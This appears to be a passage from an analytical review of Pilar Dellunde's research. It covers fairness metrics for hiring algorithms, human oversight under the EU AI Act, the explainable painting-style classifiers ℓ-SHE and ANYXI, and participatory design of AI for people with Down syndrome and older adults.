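In *Discriminación algorítmica*, written at Dellunde's university, Capellà Ricart (2024) reports that legal scholars tend to treat algorithmic discrimination as indirect. She doubts that the division between direct and indirect discrimination suits algorithms, and proposes starting from a system's accuracy for each group, including groups that combine characteristics. That would work well for face recognition, where everyone wants the system to identify them correctly, but it works less well for hiring. In the first row of the table, the system is correct for 80 per cent of group a and 92 per cent of group b, so an accuracy test would single out group a as badly served, although group a gets 50 jobs and group b gets 20.

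### Similar applicants and causal paths

Some metrics compare individuals instead of groups, following Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The co-authors write the test for unequal treatment of two people, Y and Z, as three conditions:

d(Y, Z) < tolerance

p(O=1 | I=Y) > p(O=0 | I=Y)

p(O=1 | I=Z) < p(O=0 | I=Z)

Here I stands for the individual and d for the distance between two individuals' descriptions. If all three conditions hold, Y and Z are nearly alike, but the system selects Y and rejects Z. Dellunde and colleagues point out that somebody has to define the distance. They add that comparing each person with a collection of similar people brings groups back in, and that it standardises people, so their individuality is lost.

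A more basic problem is that almost every system that answers yes or no to a large pool of applicants would fail the test, because any cutoff separates some applicants who are nearly alike, such as one selected with a score of 0.51 and one rejected with 0.49. The test also treats the more likely answer as the decision, a shortcut that the co-authors criticise earlier in the article.

Causal metrics ask what would change if a person's group changed. The causal version of demographic parity is

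p(O=1 | Do(P=a)) = p(O=1 | Do(P=b))

where "Do" means setting everyone's group to a or b, rather than observing people who already belong to it. Suppose more women than men happen to apply in a city with few vacancies. Women get fewer jobs overall, which violates demographic parity, but changing an applicant's sex while leaving the city alone would make no difference. Counterfactual metrics ask this about one person: would the firm have hired this rejected man if he had been a woman? Nobody can run that experiment, so analysts estimate the answer from existing data and a diagram of what influences what. Two analysts who draw different diagrams can reach different answers.

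Plečko and Bareinboim use such diagrams to connect demographic parity and predictive parity. They separate three routes from a person's group to a prediction. The direct route uses the group itself. The indirect route runs through things that group membership affects, such as education. The spurious route runs through things that vary with the group without being caused by it, such as age. Someone then decides whether each route counts as a "business necessity", an American legal term for differences that an employer may consider because the job requires it. A route that counts must affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome, and the other routes must have no effect on the prediction. The result is demographic parity if no route counts and predictive parity if all of them do.

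Plečko and Bareinboim keep the impossibility theorem in a restated form, in which demographic parity and strict predictive parity exclude each other unless the outcome is unrelated to the group. Dellunde and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say it effectively breaks the theorem. Plečko and Bareinboim also tested their method on the COMPAS data, imagining a court that permits only the spurious route, through age and gender. Northpointe's predictions did not meet this standard, because the direct route raised the predicted risk of non-white defendants by 6 percentage points and the indirect route raised it by nearly 8. An adjusted predictor brought both effects close to zero and came nearer to demographic parity, but did worse on predictive parity. When they varied which routes the court permitted, they found the same trade-off, and accuracy fell as well.

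The method replaces a choice between formulas with the question of which differences an employer may take into account, which a court can argue about. But an employer has an incentive to call every difference necessary, so someone else has to decide which ones are allowed.

### Harms that the metrics miss

Dellunde and colleagues end with several limits of the metrics, one of which is that many small acts of discrimination can add up to a serious harm over time. If a woman's chance of passing each of five career stages is 5 per cent lower than a comparable man's, her chance of reaching the top is about 23 per cent lower (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), though an auditor might dismiss the gap at any single stage as noise. The co-authors say that only qualitative methods can detect such cases. That seems too strong, since anyone with records of whole careers could measure the final gap. But in practice, different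 employers usually hold the records for different stages, and interviews may be the only way to see the pattern.

Group metrics also tend to ignore individual merit. An employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing 20 people from group b at random, or even by deliberately choosing the least qualified. If those people then do badly, the group's poor record seems to confirm the employer's low opinion of it. The co-authors call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also describe "reverse tokenism", in which an employer rejects a well-qualified member of the unprotected group so that it can cite that rejection as a convincing answer to rejected members of the protected group.

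The second row of the table achieves equal selection rates by turning away 24 more of group a's qualified people than the first row, without hiring anyone extra from group b. Weerts and colleagues report that some fairness algorithms do this, and that it goes against the Court of Justice's case law, which requires giving the disadvantaged group the same advantages as the favoured one.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

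The EU's AI Act, adopted a year after the *Daimon* article, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends.

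This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators say late technical standards and slow preparations in member states made compliance harder than they had expected.

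Dellunde and colleagues want people to choose values and metrics deliberately for each use, while Article 14 mainly gives someone the power to intervene once the system is running. Under both approaches, the system's output is not final. A doctor with the power to intervene can order more tests for the patient with a 10 per cent probability of disease, but only if the screen shows that probability and not just "no disease". The duty to make outputs interpretable may require this, though the article does not specify who sets the cutoff. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

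A recruiter who reviews applicants one by one also can't see that the system selects half of one group and a fifth of another. Someone has to compare the totals, and for ethnicity or religion that means handling sensitive personal data. The amended Act permits this under strict conditions, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, the organisation may use sensitive data only if it can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The permission now covers employers and others who use high-risk systems, but it doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

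## AI that explains itself and is designed with its users

A doctor or recruiter needs to know what a computer's answer is based on to overrule it sensibly. In their UAB Divulga article on ℓ-SHE, Roca-Martín and colleagues propose building programs from parts that already mean something to people, such as "dark blue" or "warm colours". The English version calls these parts "human-sized". A museum visitor can look at a painting and dispute whether it is dark, which they can't do with one of the thousands of weights in a neural network.

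### From pixels to a style

*The logical style painting classifier based on Horn clauses and explanations (ℓ-SHE)*, by Costa, Dellunde and Falomir, describes the program in enough detail for a reader to work through it by hand. The program first assigns one of 37 colour names to every pixel of a digital image, based on its hue, saturation and lightness. For example, a strongly saturated pixel with a hue between 200 and 239 is "blue" at a lightness of 50 and "dark blue" at 30. The program's rules don't use machine learning, but the boundaries between colour names come from earlier research that applied machine learning to surveys of people.

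The program then works out how much of the painting each colour covers. Velázquez's *Equestrian Portrait of Prince Balthasar Charles* is 36 per cent black and 12 per cent dark grey. From these shares the program calculates nine traits taken from the literature on art. Each style has one rule, which lists a few traits and the value required for each. In the Baroque rule, the value for darkness is 0.76, the median of 30 Baroque paintings. The medians for Impressionism and Post-Impressionism are 0.42 and 0.33, so darkness helps to identify Baroque paintings but hardly separates the other two styles.

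The most accurate version of ℓ-SHE joins the traits with Łukasiewicz's "and", the stricter of the two definitions in the loan example. The arithmetic comes down to

degree = max(0, 1 − sum of the shortfalls)

where a shortfall is the amount by which a trait falls below its required value. A painting gains nothing by exceeding a value.

For example, an imaginary painting of a harbour at dusk might be 65 per cent dark colours and 20 per cent pale ones, with 20 of the 37 named colours and 8 of the 11 basic hues.

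| Rule | Trait | Required | Harbour | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baroque | Darkness | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Baroque | Lack of pale colours | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Baroque | Contrast | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Impressionism | Diversity of colours | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Impressionism | Diversity of hues | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Impressionism | Blue | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Impressionism | Grey | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
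| Post-Impressionism | Vivid colours | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Post-Impressionism | Warm colours | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The painting is Impressionist to degree 0.88, Baroque to degree 0.80 and Post-Impressionist to degree 0.53. The program picks Impressionism and prints a sentence for each trait that scores high enough, such as "The variety of hues evidences the Impressionism style." Because the Baroque score is within 0.15 of the Impressionist score, the program adds that the painting may be Baroque and gives reasons.

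Faults are also easy to find in rules this simple. The program calculates "contrast" as the share of dark colours plus the share of pale ones, without requiring both to be present. It would therefore classify an entirely black canvas as Baroque to degree 1, and its explanation would include the contrast of dark and pale colours. A reader can work this out by hand in a minute, while finding an equivalent fault in a neural network could require a research project.

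### How often the rules are right

The best version of ℓ-SHE classified 73.3 per cent of 90 paintings correctly. But Costa and colleagues had used the same 90 paintings to set the values in the rules and to choose the 0.15 margin, so the figure partly measures how well the rules fit the paintings they came from. The co-authors acknowledge the overlap and therefore tested the program on a second set, where it scored 60.2 per cent. The Catalan article gives the size of that set as 257 paintings and the English one as 256. Both are probably slips, since the research paper lists 74 Baroque, 82 Impressionist and 91 Post-Impressionist works, a total of 247.

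The 60.2 per cent is the average of 86.5 per cent for Baroque, 53.9 for Post-Impressionism and 40.2 for Impressionism. Guessing among three styles would give about 33. The co-authors suspect that portraits lowered the accuracy, because Renoir's works in the second set are mostly portraits and those in the first are not. Each style includes only two painters, so "Baroque" here means Velázquez and Vermeer.

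The outreach article compares these results with about 75 per cent for machine learning, which makes the loss of accuracy from using readable rules look larger than it probably was. One machine-learning program mentioned in the research paper reached 75 per cent on 70 paintings, but a later one reached 65 per cent on 252 works by the same six painters. ℓ-SHE was about five points less accurate than the later program. A deep neural network tested on other paintings reached 75 to 82 per cent, depending on the style.

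The definition of "and" mattered more than those five points. When the co-authors replaced Łukasiewicz's definition with the one that takes the smallest number, accuracy on the second set fell to 48.2 per cent. That version labelled every Baroque painting correctly, but mainly because it labelled most of the others Baroque too.

*An art painting style explainable classifier grounded on logical and commonsense reasoning* (Costa, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2023) lists four flaws in ℓ-SHE: low accuracy, thin definitions of the styles, no proper way to break ties, and values set by hand. The paper credits Dellunde, one of its four authors, with work on the concept, the formalisation and the writing, but not with the experiments.

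Their new program, ANYXI, uses four traits per style and calculates the required values from its training paintings. The researchers pooled both sets, a total of 337 paintings, then repeatedly trained the program on nine tenths of them and tested it on the rest. It got 70.6 per cent right, compared with 71.2 per cent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard for people to read.

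This nearly closes the gap, but the random forest used only the same twelve colour traits. The result shows that three readable rules can use those traits about as well as an opaque model can, but not that they can match a model that also uses brushwork and subject matter. ANYXI also had a slight advantage, because the researchers took two of its tie-breaking thresholds from paintings later used in the test.

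### Whether a reason helps anyone spot a mistake

The same paper reports a survey of 150 volunteers, who read colour-based descriptions of the three styles and matched paintings to them. After excluding those who knew too many of the works, the researchers analysed the answers of 60 people, who were right 78 per cent of the time. So people can use the descriptions, although participants saw whole paintings and may have recognised a style from a ballet dress or a brushstroke rather than its colours.

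Neither study tested whether the program's reasons help people notice its errors. To test this, researchers would have to show people correct and incorrect classifications, with and without reasons, and count how often they accept the incorrect ones. Reasons could easily make errors harder to notice, because ℓ-SHE prints only evidence for a style, so even a wrong answer comes with supporting evidence. Since the volunteers were, if anything, more accurate than ANYXI, a person who trusted the program might do worse than one who ignored it.

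ℓ-SHE's only warning is its second opinion, and it is weak. By the research paper's counts for the second set, the second opinion was correct for 27 of the 101 paintings the program got wrong, but it also appeared for roughly a fifth of the paintings the program got right. ANYXI has no such warning. It rated van Gogh's *Thatched Cottages in the Sunshine* 0.86 Post-Impressionist and 0.75 Impressionist, close enough for ℓ-SHE to have added a second opinion, but its explanation mentions only Post-Impressionism. Costa and colleagues leave warnings about borderline cases to future work. They compare ANYXI with GUAJE, a toolbox for building readable fuzzy classifiers, which classified the same painting as "probably Post-Impressionism or Impressionism" and listed what would have changed the answer.

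A better explanation would use the shortfalls. The harbour painting missed being Baroque mainly because it wasn't dark enough, and the program has already calculated by how much. Someone refused a loan likewise needs to know which requirement they missed and by how much. The rules could supply this with no loss of accuracy.

The approach is much less certain to suit a bank. The 2023 paper does connect explanations to fairness, stating that without them it becomes hard to claim responsibility and easier to overlook biased training data. But paintings are an easier case, because art historians had described the styles long before anyone wrote a program. There is no settled description of a reliable borrower, and an application doesn't show whether the loan will be repaid. Losing five percentage points of accuracy matters little in a museum, but would mean 500 more mistakes for a bank with 10,000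 applicants. A rule such as "at least two lifts in the building" may also be easy to understand and still be unfair, though applicants could at least dispute it.

Researchers now also try to give meaning to features that a model has learned, which weakens the 2021 contrast between the two kinds of program. In *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent* (2026), a neural network breaks a painting down into learned features with verbal labels, and a second program writes a description from them before considering date or cultural context. These labels may fit badly because they are attached after the features are learned, whereas in ℓ-SHE people chose the concepts first and the program then measured them.

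The system's closest match for Picasso's *The Blue Room* (1901) was a Cubist-style study by André Lhote (about 1918). The paper attributes this to Picasso's influence on Lhote. That may be right, but one could claim influence between many pairs of modern painters, so Picasso's influence on Lhote is poor evidence that the features are labelled correctly.

Researchers can also test the form of an explanation. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) has AI models classify images under several conditions, including a bare label, a short justification in plain language, a list of visible features, and axioms in a formal logic. The axioms are the closest to ℓ-SHE, because a program can check them for consistency. But consistent axioms can still describe the wrong bird, for example, and a person has to catch the error.

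### Asking the people who will use it

A "human-sized" explanation may still not suit every user. For example, ANYXI may justify an answer by the contrast between red and green, which is little help to someone who can't tell them apart. It also doesn't adapt explanations to the user's background, an acknowledged limitation. Developers can find such problems early through participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help decide what it should do and how.

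Dellunde has written about this most directly in English. *A social approach to artificial intelligence systems for people with Down syndrome* (Dellunde i Clavé and Moyà-Köhler, 2025) is a qualitative review of 47 peer-reviewed studies published between 2014 and 2024. The studies were selected from four databases under the PRISMA 2020 guidelines, a standard for reporting how reviewers search for and choose studies. The systems were mainly for education, communication, emotional regulation, mobility and employment, and most used deep learning or intelligent robots. Few projects had used participatory design, and few systems had reached everyday use.

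The review can't establish that the systems stayed in the laboratory because nobody had asked the users, since a short research grant could explain both findings. Dellunde i Clavé and Moyà-Köhler call a shift to "participatory, rights-based approaches" essential if the technology is to support autonomy and inclusion. If people with Down syndrome have a right to a say in tools made for them, the case for asking them doesn't depend on whether the tools then sell or work better. The claim that participation produces better products would need studies that compare systems built with and without it.

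The preference for deep learning is also hard to reconcile with the painting article's argument. Users who help design a communication aid need to understand, at least roughly, what it does, and a person with an intellectual disability may need a different explanation than a programmer or a parent would. Parts small enough for a person to follow might help, but a rule that a logician can read easily could be as hard for that user to understand as a neural network.

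AppPhil, Dellunde's project on social network apps, approached design through values. According to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona profile, the Catalan association of public universities funded it, and Dellunde worked with four other investigators and one grant-holder. The profile lists no outreach article from the project in Catalan or Spanish, so there is less information about its conclusions than about its team.

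Value-based design means deciding which human values a technology should serve before building it, and then turning those values into features. For example, a team that puts users' well-being first might make a feed stop after half an hour, while a team that puts their freedom first might make that limit optional. *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms* (Figueroa, Marin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of problem. Designers can do this without consulting users, so value-based design is not necessarily participatory.

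The nursing-home project, "Robots meet older people", ran from September 2023 to August 2026. Miquel Domènech led it, with Dellunde as an investigator and Moyà-Köhler as a collaborator. A Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona page describes what is apparently the same project under the name RoMeO. The plan was to measure residents' attitudes to robots and observe life in one home during a pilot. Older people were to take part in the research, which is not the same as designing the robot, and the description doesn't mention any decisions that residents would make about it.

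The same circle also produced related work without Dellunde as an author. In *Placing a robot in healthcare*, Ramirez Nethersole, Domènech and Vallès-Peris study how a care robot was tested in a nursing home and describe the struggle to construct, repair and maintain "glimpses of robot autonomy".
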